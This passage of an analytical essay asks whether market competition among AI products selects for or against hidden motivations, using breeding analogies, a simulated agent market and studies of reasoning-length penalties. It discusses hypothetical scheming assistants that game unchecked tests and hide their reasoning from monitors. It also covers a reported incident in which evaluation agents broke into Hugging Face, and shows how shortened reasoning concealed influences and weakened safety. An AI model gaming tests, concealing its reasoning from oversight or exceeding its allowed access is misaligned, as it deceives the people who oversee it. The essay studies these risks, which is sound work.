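Picking the top product is hardly better for the hidden trait than picking at random if the correlation is −0.05, but at −0.8 it gives the buyer most of the benefit of a good audit without an audit. Much of the disagreement over the commercial argument is about where in this range the true correlation lies, and it could differ a lot from one motivation to another.

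The correlation between a hidden trait and customers' choices is zero by assumption for the three coding assistants with equal scores. It could be substantial for a motivation that regularly spoils everyday work, because a model that often skips steps will probably score worse. It can also have the wrong sign, as it seems to for sycophancy, because customers' preferences favour the bad trait.

The kind of noise that gave the two identical models different scores on Chatbot Arena weakens the effect further. If noise made up half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of −0.8 would shrink to about −0.57, because luck would account for part of the winner's score.

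The calculation so far covers only the product that the buyer picks. For the next generation to improve, its developers have to carry over whatever made the winner good. Walsh (2018), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a set of lecture notes on genetics, gives the standard formula for the response of trait $y$ to selection on trait $x$:

$$CR_y = i_x \, h_x \, h_y \, r_A \, \sigma_y$$

The selection intensity $i_x$ is how many standard deviations above average the selected parents are, which is 1.54 for the best of ten. The heritability $h^2$ of a trait is the share of its variation that parents reliably pass on. $r_A$ is the correlation between the heritable parts of the two traits, and $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of $y$.

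A product might sell well because of a discount or a partnership with a popular app, neither of which affects its successor's weights. If only half of the variation in each trait carried over to the next generation, $h_x h_y$ would be 0.5. Even with $r_A$ at −0.8, the hidden trait would then shift by 0.62 standard deviations in that generation instead of 1.23.

Walsh also warns against assuming that a correlation among parents will appear in their offspring. In one of his examples, selection on one trait raises a second trait by 5 units among the selected parents, and the second trait has a heritability of 0.3. The second trait could rise, fall or stay the same in the next generation, depending on how the heritable parts of the two traits are related. Multiplying 5 by 0.3 to predict a rise of 1.5 units can therefore give the wrong answer.

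Walsh describes two sources of heritable correlations between traits. Some genes affect both traits, which creates a lasting link. Other genes happen to occur together, and this link decays over time. AI products could have both kinds. If reporting errors honestly makes a model better at programming, the two will stay correlated. But the companies with the best engineers may also happen to spend the most on safety. Their products would then combine high scores with good motivations until a rival copied the engineering and skipped the safety work.

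Customers may fail to reduce a trait they object to if it is linked to one they want. In one of Walsh's examples, the selected soybean plants averaged 10 units more protein even though the regression showed direct selection against protein, because selection for higher yield raised it. In another, two traits always vary together, and the second changes by two units for each unit of the first. Selection favours the first trait and opposes the second half as strongly, so neither changes. Customers who want a coding assistant to be more persistent and less tricky could likewise get neither, if every more persistent assistant on sale is also proportionately more tricky.

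### How much information a choice carries

Counting bits is another way to compare market selection with training. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of OpenRouter's 651 models conveys at most $\log_2 651 \approx 9.3$ bits.

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit per episode, meaning one attempt at a task. That is very little for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, but training uses many attempts. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the bits in two cases. In one of the company's own experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which gives at most 5.3 million bits. The actual totals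 may be lower, since each result from a model that passes 90% of the time conveys only about 0.47 bits on average.

The researchers also had indirect evidence that what a model learns through reinforcement learning takes little room to store. They used a method called LoRA, which trains small add-ons to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. On mathematics problems, a model with 8 billion weights learned as well with the smallest add-on, which had about 3 million adjustable numbers, as it did when all its weights could change. The researchers had predicted this from the count of bits.

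Companies can learn more from a market than a single pick conveys, since they see sales figures for many products. But even a complete ranking of all 651 models by sales would convey at most about 5,150 bits, roughly a sixtieth of the limit for the mathematics experiment. A company could collect new rankings every month, but each would largely repeat the last.

However, the number of bits is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, notes that reinforcement learning often turns a model that can barely do a task into one that does it almost perfectly. This can take only hundreds or thousands of training steps, and large gains sometimes appear within ten. Pretraining provides far more bits, but most of them concern which word comes next in a passage, whereas all the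 bits from reinforcement learning concern success at the task. The post adds that this works only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, because a few bits can't teach it a language from scratch.

So the content of the bits matters at least as much as their number. Customers' choices reflect price, speed, quality and brand, and perhaps motivation to a small degree. If a product's score and its hidden trait both follow bell curves, the information that one carries about the other is

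$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 (1 - \rho^2)$$

If a product's performance score has a correlation of −0.8 with a hidden motivation, knowing the exact score gives about 0.74 bits of information about that motivation. With a correlation of −0.05, it gives about 0.002 bits, so even a buyer who measured performance perfectly would learn almost nothing about the motivation.

### What one well-aimed bit requires

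A defender of the commercial argument can reply that one bit may be enough. If half of all coding assistants inserted advertisements into their users' programs, customers who hate the advertisements would need to make only one yes-or-no distinction, and they could make it without understanding the weights. If they all bought from the other half, the advertisements would disappear within one generation. The market's low capacity therefore doesn't rule out its removing a particular trait.

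This reply is right about advertisements, but it assumes that some products lack the trait, that their successors will lack it too, and that customers' choices depend on it. We can be less sure of these assumptions when the trait is a motivation.

If every assistant inserted advertisements, customers would have nothing better to switch to. The variance in the Price equation would be zero, and so would the selection term, no matter how much customers disliked the advertisements. The same could easily be true of hidden motivations. If companies all reward their models for passing tests, the models may all learn to game tests to a similar extent. Customers could still stop using AI, but that would shrink the market without improving the average product.

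Svensson stresses that selection and inheritance are separate processes in biology, so selection can act strongly on a trait that isn't heritable and leave the next generation unchanged. An AI company can pass on a model's weights by training them further, or it can start again with new weights and keep only the training recipe (the data, code and rewards). In the second case, a good motivation carries over only if the recipe reliably produces it. If the motivation arose partly by chance in one training run, the company may not be able to reproduce it, even if customers rewarded it.

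Selecting recipes may still be effective. Frank's 2025 paper describes a simplified version of a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 binary digits, and only one string counts as a success. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so selection alone would almost never find it. But if each individual can also try random changes to its string during its lifetime, those that start closer to the target succeed more often and have more offspring. The offspring inherit the original string, without the changes, yet selection still finds strings from which learning works well. A market could improve recipes in the same way if sales depend on the result the recipe should produce.

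For market selection to act on a hidden motivation, the motivation must affect sales, and this is the hardest condition to meet. Many customers never see an assistant game a test that nobody checks, whereas they see advertisements at once.

Companies sometimes remove a visible trait without any selection among products. OpenAI did this when it withdrew the update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. Even if unhappy customers prompted the change, it belongs to the retraining term of the Price equation because the company altered its own product. A company can make such a change even when every rival has the same fault. But it has to identify the problem and know how to fix it, which is much easier for flattery than for a motivation that rarely affects what users see.

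### A simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experimental example of a correlated response in AI products. The researchers set up markets of 20 AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a market tried the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The model's separate reasoning mode was off, but agents could still write out their working in the answer.

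Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. The researchers then applied one of two payment rules:

- In the *accuracy market*, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free.
- In the *token market*, each token of output cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". They never told the agents or the model that rewrote the prompts how payment worked, and the agents had no memory or feedback, so no agent could have planned how to earn more.

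Under these rules, a typical starting agent in either market would have gone bankrupt after about five rounds. An agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and the starting average was 37%. In the token market, it had to use no more than 100 tokens per answer, and the starting average was 309.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition, with no payments or bankruptcies. They removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. This shows what rewriting does on its own. They ran each of the three conditions ten times, and these were the averages:

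| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The accuracy market produced accurate agents. The token market produced agents that used few tokens, but their accuracy collapsed, although the market's rules neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy. The prompts that evolved in the accuracy market instructed the model to work step by step and double-check its calculations, while those in the token market called it a "silent calculator" and forbade it to show any reasoning. A language model is much better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, so the prompts that saved tokens also made the answers less accurate.

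Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was almost as strong within each condition, including the neutral one (0.78), so selection didn't create it. It came from how the model responds to different prompts, and the token market selected among agents that already varied in this way.

In the neutral condition, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% without any selection, perhaps because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. With only ten runs, neither this rise nor the rise in token use was statistically significant. Still, the 94% in the accuracy market should be compared with this 67% rather than with 37%. That difference was significant, but the difference in token use between the accuracy market and the neutral condition was not, so the researchers attribute only three of the four changes in the two markets to selection.

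In the Price equation, a general tendency for rewriting to improve accuracy would be grouped with retraining, because both are changes between a product and its successor. If that tendency was real, selection in the token market outweighed it and drove accuracy down, the reverse of the example with three products. Selection was much stronger in the token market. About two of the 20 agents went bankrupt in an average round, and in eight of the ten runs the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. Few real markets replace a tenth of their products that often, or always replace them with copies of the most profitable ones.

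The experiment shows that a market can substantially change a trait it doesn't directly reward, without anyone intending it. It doesn't show how often this happens. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they knew that written steps improve accuracy, so the correlation of 0.82 is high by design. They also used only one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings after a pilot.

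The more serious limit for AI motivations is that the researchers varied only the prompts and kept the weights fixed. A prompt can stop a model from showing its work, and it may bring out one of the motivations that the weights already support, but it can't give the weights a new one. The researchers also didn't measure anything like a motivation. They measured accuracy and token use, which are both visible in the output.

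Neither market rewarded both low token use and correct answers. Real customers usually pay for tokens and also care whether the answers are right, and few would keep paying for a calculator that is wrong 90% of the time. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where buyers check the work, but note that buyers in some fields can't or don't check. They suggest a market with both incentives as a follow-up. Such a market would favor prompts that cut only wasted words over those that skip necessary steps, because wrong answers would lose money.

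## Animal breeding as a model of market selection

Breeders have reshaped animals for thousands of years by breeding from the ones they liked, without knowing about genes. Customers similarly choose AI models without seeing the weights, and several writers have used the comparison to predict how competition will change AI. Some expect models as obliging as dogs, while others expect something closer to pests. Their predictions depend on whether choosing by behaviour changes the dispositions behind it, and in which direction.

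### Competition and selfish behaviour

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the best-known pessimistic prediction in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems will meet all three, and that competition among companies and militaries will then favour selfish systems.

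Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at others' expense, with or without any intent. One of his examples is a parasitic fluke that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke doesn't need to want anything to do this, so even if Hendrycks is right that selfish behaviour will spread, it doesn't follow that models will have selfish motivations.

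He describes two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one so involved in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. The second will probably stay in use longer, just as old accounting software persists because the customer built a business around it. So selection for products that are hard to remove needn't put anything like a wish to survive into the weights.

Another of his examples is closer to motivation. Some companies will tell their AI agents never to break the law, and less scrupulous ones will tell them not to get caught. An agent with the weaker rule has all the other's options and a few more, so it will do better whenever it can gain by breaking the law undetected. This advantage is real, but it comes from the company's instructions, and two agents with these different rules could be running on identical weights. The advantage also shrinks as detection improves.

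Cowen starts from much the same premise and reaches a milder conclusion. His Marginal Revolution post gives the example of women who prefer "cads", men who sleep around. The preference can spread even though it is bad for the women, because their sons may also sleep around and pass on their mothers' genes. He sees nothing comparable in the market for AI. He is right that a model's successors don't inherit its customers' tastes, but customers can prefer something that harms them without inheritance, as they do with sycophancy.

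He also suggests that a large consumer sector could be a relatively benevolent counterweight to military models, which buyers will choose for obedience. But even a military buyer sees only whether a model follows orders, and a scheming assistant would follow them as long as obeying kept it in use.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI products can meet Lewontin's conditions, and point out that dogs do too. They argue that Hendrycks's conclusion relies on the narrower condition of blind selection, in which nobody decides who reproduces.

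Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development is a marginal case on most of them. Companies copy each other's ideas, which mixes the lines of descent. Engineers make large, planned changes, whereas mutations are mostly small and undirected. Above all, people decide which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, applying a common test from biology, which is whether humans control reproduction.

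The direction of selection then depends on the breeder. People have bred many dogs for meekness, often killing the aggressive ones, and have bred others to fight. An army could likewise breed lethal AI systems, so Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". This view of selection is more defensible than the claim that competition always favours selfishness or always removes it, but it assumes that breeders can recognise the disposition they want. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted in the paper, makes the same assumption when he expects a system that didn't do what people want to "soon die out".

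Darwin wrote, in a passage the paper also quotes, that "man can act only on external and visible characters", while nature can act on every internal organ. This is because an internal difference can affect survival even if nobody sees it, whereas it can affect buyers' choices only if they notice its effects.

Boudry and Friederich discuss an AI that works out what its makers are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a truly Darwinian version of the scenario would need many generations of models, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever responding effectively. Both replies work well against Hendrycks, who thinks competition creates selfishness, but they give much less support to the commercial argument. If training produces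 a scheming assistant by some other route, customers still have to get rid of it, and Boudry and Friederich explicitly set that kind of case aside.

Boudry and Friederich's best example of a market that made a dangerous technology safer is aviation. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident, and the security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed at Pan Am contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich give regulation part of the credit. Passengers could choose safer airlines because crashes are public and investigators usually find out what caused them, but nobody publishes a comparable record of AI motivations.

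They concede that AI systems are much more opaque than aircraft or nuclear reactors, but reply that breeders didn't understand the inner workings of what they bred either. Potato growers sometimes ended up with poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again. This shows that opacity is nothing new, but also that people who select on visible traits can miss a hidden and harmful one, although they find out fairly quickly that a potato is poisonous once someone eats it.

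### Selecting for intelligence

Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher think the comparison with breeding should worry people. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. (In a letter to the journal, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction useful but say that regulators can't apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.)

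Even breeding AI systems could go wrong, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release about the paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Farmers selected for traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect on their control over the animals' reproduction. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape their control.

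This claim treats capability and controllability as correlated traits, so that selecting for the first reduces the second. If this is right, selection on outward performance does change the motivations inside the models, and for the worse. But the release somewhat understates what breeders did. Dog breeders who killed aggressive animals were selecting directly for ease of control, and they succeeded.

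Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), objects that greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He notes that people have been selecting chess computers for strength for decades, and the programs are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. However, a chess program can act only on a chessboard. A reader commenting on Boudry's later post, *What Does AI Want?*, raises a more relevant case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in an August 2026 investigation that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

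This partly supports both sides. The agents' skill made them hard to contain, as Müller and colleagues would predict. But the trouble they caused seems to have come from an interest in scores, which has little to do with survival or dominance. Boudry may therefore be right that those desires don't come with intelligence.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people select. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues warn that even if AI companies select for docility, other platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters, and markets may reward a quick release over a safe one. Boudry replies that this is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers, each following their own preferences, produced the old crop varieties, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that every AI will turn out selfish in the same way. That seems right where customers'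 tastes differ, but where they share a taste, as they seem to for confident answers, thousands of independent choices select for the same trait.

Boudry says the deception that researchers already observe is mostly an imitation of human writing, and that it lowers a model's fitness anyway because AI companies train against it. He also cites Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has driven companies toward better alignment, since newer models score higher on alignment tests. But in this account the companies find and correct the deception, and customers at most give them a reason to do so. A model's score can rise because its motivations have improved or because bad motivations show up less in tests.

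Boudry condensed his critique into a letter to PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They write that evaluation of increasingly complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge the systems by their outward traits. This limits how well tests can rule out rare catastrophic failures, and they add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse. Boudry replies that they are probably right about evaluation and that it carries some risk, but that until recently all breeders relied on outward traits too.

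I think both points hold, because they concern different things.

The breeders' record is evidence that selecting on behaviour can change how animals typically behave. It provides little evidence about failures so rare that nobody sees them during selection. Such a failure could also do more harm in an AI model than in a dog. A dog that bites after ten calm years injures one or two people, whereas thousands of copies of a model can share the same weights and fail in the same way.

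Boudry is also calm because he thinks AI systems lack the fixed drives of evolved creatures and have only narrow goals that depend on context. That may be true of current models, but a narrow motivation can still do harm. The ratings-driven assistant, for example, games the test even though it has no instinct for self-preservation.

### The farm foxes

The most famous experiment on breeding for behaviour began in the Soviet Union in 1959. Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019, *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*). He put a hand into each cage and bred from the foxes that reacted least fearfully, about the tamest 10% of each generation according to *Human Social Evolution*. Behaviour changed markedly within about ten generations. The researchers also bred a separate line from the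 most aggressive foxes (*Fear and Foxes*), and they still keep foxes not selected for behaviour.

Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues (2026), at the institute that runs the experiment, compared tame, aggressive and unselected foxes in *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes*. They shut eight females from each group in animal carriers for ten minutes and measured cortisol, a stress hormone. It rose sharply in the aggressive and unselected foxes but not measurably in the tame ones, which also had less cortisol before the test and two hours after it.

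*The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis* (2023), an earlier study with 11 foxes per group, found that stress did raise cortisol in the tame foxes, though by less than in the others. Their resting level did not differ significantly from that of unselected foxes. The evidence for a weaker stress response is therefore firmer than the evidence for a lower resting level.

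Belyaev selected the foxes for how they reacted to people, and their hormones changed too. Some of the hormonal change could be due to chance, since small populations drift apart even without selection. But Gulevich and colleagues point out that tame rats from a similar breeding experiment also have lower levels of a stress hormone than aggressive ones, which makes chance a less likely explanation. This is fairly good evidence that selecting for behaviour can change the internal mechanisms that produce it.

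Lord and colleagues traced the ancestors of the foxes bred for tameness to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. Old photographs and records show that some of those farm foxes were already friendly, spotted or floppy-eared. Popular accounts, however, say that selection for tameness turned wild foxes into something like dogs, with floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, a set of traits biologists call the domestication syndrome.

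The experiment's figures are also less striking than the story. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, but ears stayed floppy unusually long in only 0.23% and 0.17% respectively. If tameness and such traits were causally linked, the tamer foxes within the selected group should be more likely to have them. Lord and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found none.

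Other biologists objected in the letter *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that these criteria are too strict and exclude features that most domesticated animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answer that the only trait clearly shared is tameness, and that this is true by definition. A preliminary study of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, supports them on one point, finding that wild and farmed foxes differed more from each other than selected and unselected farmed foxes did.

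Belyaev scored foxes on fear, and selection changed their stress hormones, which are closely involved in fear. There is much less evidence that it changed traits unrelated to fear. By analogy, if customers reliably abandoned assistants that visibly tricked them, this might well change the computation behind visible trickery. The fox results give no reason to expect that it would also make assistants more honest in work that nobody checks.

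The foxes' history also helps explain why they changed so fast. The founders already varied in friendliness, so Belyaev could select the friendlier ones. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

### What the fox breeders had that customers lack

Belyaev tested every fox for the disposition he wanted by putting a hand in its cage and watching how it reacted. Customers choosing a coding assistant instead compare things like price or the share of problems solved. Belyaev's test also measured behaviour, but a fox doesn't know that calm foxes get to breed, so it has no reason to fake calmness. A scheming assistant might pass such a test because it understands what the test is for.

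The breeders also applied strong selection for a long time. Suppose customers selected AI models just as strictly, and traits were passed on just as reliably, but customers chose by a performance score that correlated only 0.05 with good motivation. Each generation would improve motivation a twentieth as much as direct selection would. Foxes normally breed once a year, so their first ten generations took about a decade. AI models would need 200 generations for the same change, which would take nearly 70 years at three releases a year. With a correlation of 0.8, it would take about four years.

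The researchers could compare the tame foxes with unselected ones. The AI market has no such comparison group, and customers' choices and developers' training both affect the same products. If models become more honest over the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed.

Developers can imitate Belyaev better than customers can. They can test how every candidate model treats users, using the same tests for each, including some no customer would think to run, and build the next version from the models that do best. Boudry and Friederich count this selection by developers as domestication, along with consumer choice and regulation, and Belyaev's fox experiment supports this part of their analogy best.

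## What pressure on price and latency changes inside a model

Customers can check a model's price and speed more easily than anything else about it, so competition puts steady pressure on both. That pressure can affect a motivation only if the motivation makes the model slower or more expensive to run.

### What customers pay for

AI companies charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model produces (output) than for the text a customer sends (input). Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 went on sale in November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at the same prices as Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of those prices.

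OpenAI counts a model's written reasoning as output even when it hides that reasoning from the customer, according to its *Reasoning models* guide. In an example from its user forum (*How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*), a model uses 3,000 tokens of reasoning to produce a 300-token answer, and the customer pays for about 3,300. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that in benchmark runs with reasoning switched on, a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens went to reasoning.

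Companies also sell speed separately. Anthropic's fast mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI offers discounts of 30% or 40% on some models to customers who can wait two or eight hours. These options presumably run the same weights on different hardware or at a different priority. A company can also cut its price by accepting a smaller profit, so much of the competition on price and speed doesn't change the network.

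### The cost of a forward pass

In the simplest kind of language model, every weight takes part in every forward pass. Such a model with $N$ weights needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or $2N$ operations for each token, plus some work that grows with the length of the text so far. A chip takes the same time to multiply any two numbers.

If further training turned the task-driven coding assistant into the scheming one without changing the network's size, each token would take as long as before and use nearly the same electricity. Customers who choose on price and speed can't favour either assistant as long as the difference between them stays within the forward pass.

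A motivation could still have a cost of another kind. A network has a limited number of weights, and those that support a private purpose may be less useful for programming. But that cost would appear as slightly worse work at the same price, and training would act on it long before customers did. (Gradient descent may also have its own preference for fast computation, whatever customers pay.)

Some designs vary the amount of calculation per token. Networks with variable depth stop early on easy tokens or repeat layers on hard ones, so a motivation that needed more layers would take longer to compute. In some services, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which makes predictable text faster to generate. A private purpose that led to unusual wording would slow such a service slightly. Many large models instead vary which weights they use. They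 contain sub-networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The usual router selects the same number of experts every time, so its choice hardly affects the amount of calculation.

### Twenty tokens out of two thousand

Every token of written reasoning costs money and takes time, so price pressure does apply to motivations that show up in that reasoning. Suppose the scheming assistant produces 2,000 output tokens to fix a program and spends 20 of them on its own goals, perhaps considering whether anyone will review the change. At $40 per million output tokens, the job costs 8 cents, and those 20 tokens cost less than a tenth of a cent. An assistant that wrote only the other 1,980 tokens would be 1% cheaper and about 1% faster.

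Customers would struggle to notice this among much larger differences in token use and cost. In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 200 mathematics, coding and science problems to a range of models and counted their output tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly four times as many tokens as Opus 4.7, with similar accuracy (84.5% and 83.0%). Running GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting instead of medium raised accuracy from 86% to 90% and almost tripled the cost. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which alone changed the count for the same text by up to 10%.

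| Difference | Extra output cost |
|---|---|
| 20 private tokens added to 1,980 | 1% |
| Another company's way of dividing text into tokens | up to 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra instead of Claude Fable 5.2, at list price | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 at highest instead of medium effort | 182% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.7 | 282% |

Du and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which token use varied widely, so the gaps on ordinary work are probably smaller. But token use also varies within a single model. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that a model's list price isn't the price of a finished task, because the amount of hidden reasoning varies. When the reasoning is hidden, customers see only how many tokens they paid for, not what the model used them for.

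At the highest published elasticity, a 1% higher price reduces use by about 1.1%. Even if that loss compounded with every release, as small disadvantages do over generations in biology, the scheming assistant would take about 63 releases to lose half its use relative to its rival. At three releases a year, that is 21 years, and a developer would probably have replaced the whole training method several times by then.

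### Penalties on length

Developers can apply much more precise pressure than customers can, by rewarding short reasoning during training. *Stop Overthinking*, a 2025 survey by Sui and colleagues, covers many methods for shortening reasoning, and *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) describes several families of them. Some skip less useful tokens or compress chunks of reasoning, and others subtract a length penalty from the reward. A more radical family moves the reasoning into the network's internal states, where it produces no text to read.

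Developers can't switch reasoning off without making the answers worse. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model scored 77.1% with reasoning and 53.0% without it, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens when reasoning.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to apply the pressure. CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for written reasoning. Let $|y|$ be the length of an attempt, and let $c$ be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

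- *ThinkPrune* cuts every attempt off at a fixed number of tokens and gives a reward of 1 if the correct answer arrived in time.
- *L1* states a target length $b$ in the prompt and gives the reward $c - \alpha\,\bigl|b - |y|\bigr|$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.
- The *group length penalty* compares several attempts at the same problem. A correct attempt receives

$$1 + \beta\left(0.5 - \frac{|y| - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}\right)$$

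Here $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The scheming assistant's 20 private tokens affect its reward differently under each of these rules. Under ThinkPrune, they have no effect unless they push the answer past the limit. L1 penalises them if the attempt is already longer than the target, but rewards them if it is too short. Under the group penalty, they lower the reward by $0.02\beta$ if the attempts range from 1,500 to 2,500 tokens. That is tiny compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer, but it applies to every attempt that includes them, and gradient descent can adjust the weights that made those tokens likely.

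A length penalty can select against written scheming that no customer would notice. However, a model can save the tokens either by losing the private goal or by pursuing it without writing anything down, and all three formulas reward both in the same way.

### Whether shorter reasoning removes a consideration

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains how a request can influence a model's answer without that influence appearing in the written reasoning. The request can shape the reasoning, which then shapes the answer, but it can also affect the answer directly, through calculations in the forward pass that bypass the reasoning.

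Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested which of these happens under pressure to be brief. They trained three small open models with each of the three rules on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, then tried to sway the models' answers on other topics. A separate model read only the reasoning and judged whether the attempt had any influence.

In the medical test, the researchers added a misleading sentence to exam questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Before L1 training, Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer 33 percentage points more often when the sentence was there. After training with a target of 512 tokens, the difference was 39 points. But among the responses that gave the suggested answer, the share whose reasoning seemed to ignore the sentence rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, more often mentioned the sentence but presented it as agreeing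 with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds.

The researchers also tested sycophancy by showing the models the opinions of a user who wanted advice. Even models whose reasoning was up to 70% shorter usually still mentioned those opinions. They also adjusted their advice to suit the user's opinions about as much as before; the largest change was a fall of 7.4 percentage points.

Shorter reasoning therefore did little to remove either influence, and under the strictest limit in the medical test it mostly removed the evidence. Less extreme limits removed much less of it. A misleading sentence in a prompt isn't a motivation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also didn't test models on long tasks in which they act on their own.

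Pressure on length can also change behaviour in unintended ways. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by MacDermott and colleagues (2025), in which models penalised for each word learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. In their own study, the main side effect was inconsistent decisions. Before the training, one model given a set of medical records predicted diabetes for every patient whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, and for almost nobody else. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for those patients and about a quarter of its answers for patients with normal blood sugar, although its reasoning still presented blood sugar as the main factor.

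Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, studied safety behaviour that developers had deliberately trained into models. Qwen3-8B responded safely to 68.8% of 400 harmful requests, but a version trained with L1 did so for 58.8%. The L1 version also completed more harmful tasks when it could use tools. Yet its accuracy across 29 languages rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, and it became slightly better at indicating that a text didn't contain the answer to a question. A customer who compared the two on accuracy and price would have chosen the L1 version, even though it was less safe.

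Zeng and colleagues note that even harmless-looking further training can weaken safety behaviour, so the length penalty may not be the cause. But telling the original model to be concise, which changes no weights, also lowered its share of safe responses, to 63.0%. When Zeng and colleagues included safety in the training objective, they shortened reasoning by 19.3% with a much smaller loss of safety, and one model became considerably safer.

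### Smaller models and distillation

Competition on price also favours smaller networks, because they need fewer operations per token. (They don't always make a finished job cheaper. Du and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3.5 model used 4.4 times fewer tokens than the smallest, and was right three times as often.) One common way to make a small model is distillation, which works like this:

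1. The developer collects a large set of prompts.
2. A large model, the teacher, answers them. The developer records the text or, with full access to the teacher, the probability it gave to every possible next token.
3. Gradient descent adjusts a smaller model, the student, to make its outputs more like the teacher's.
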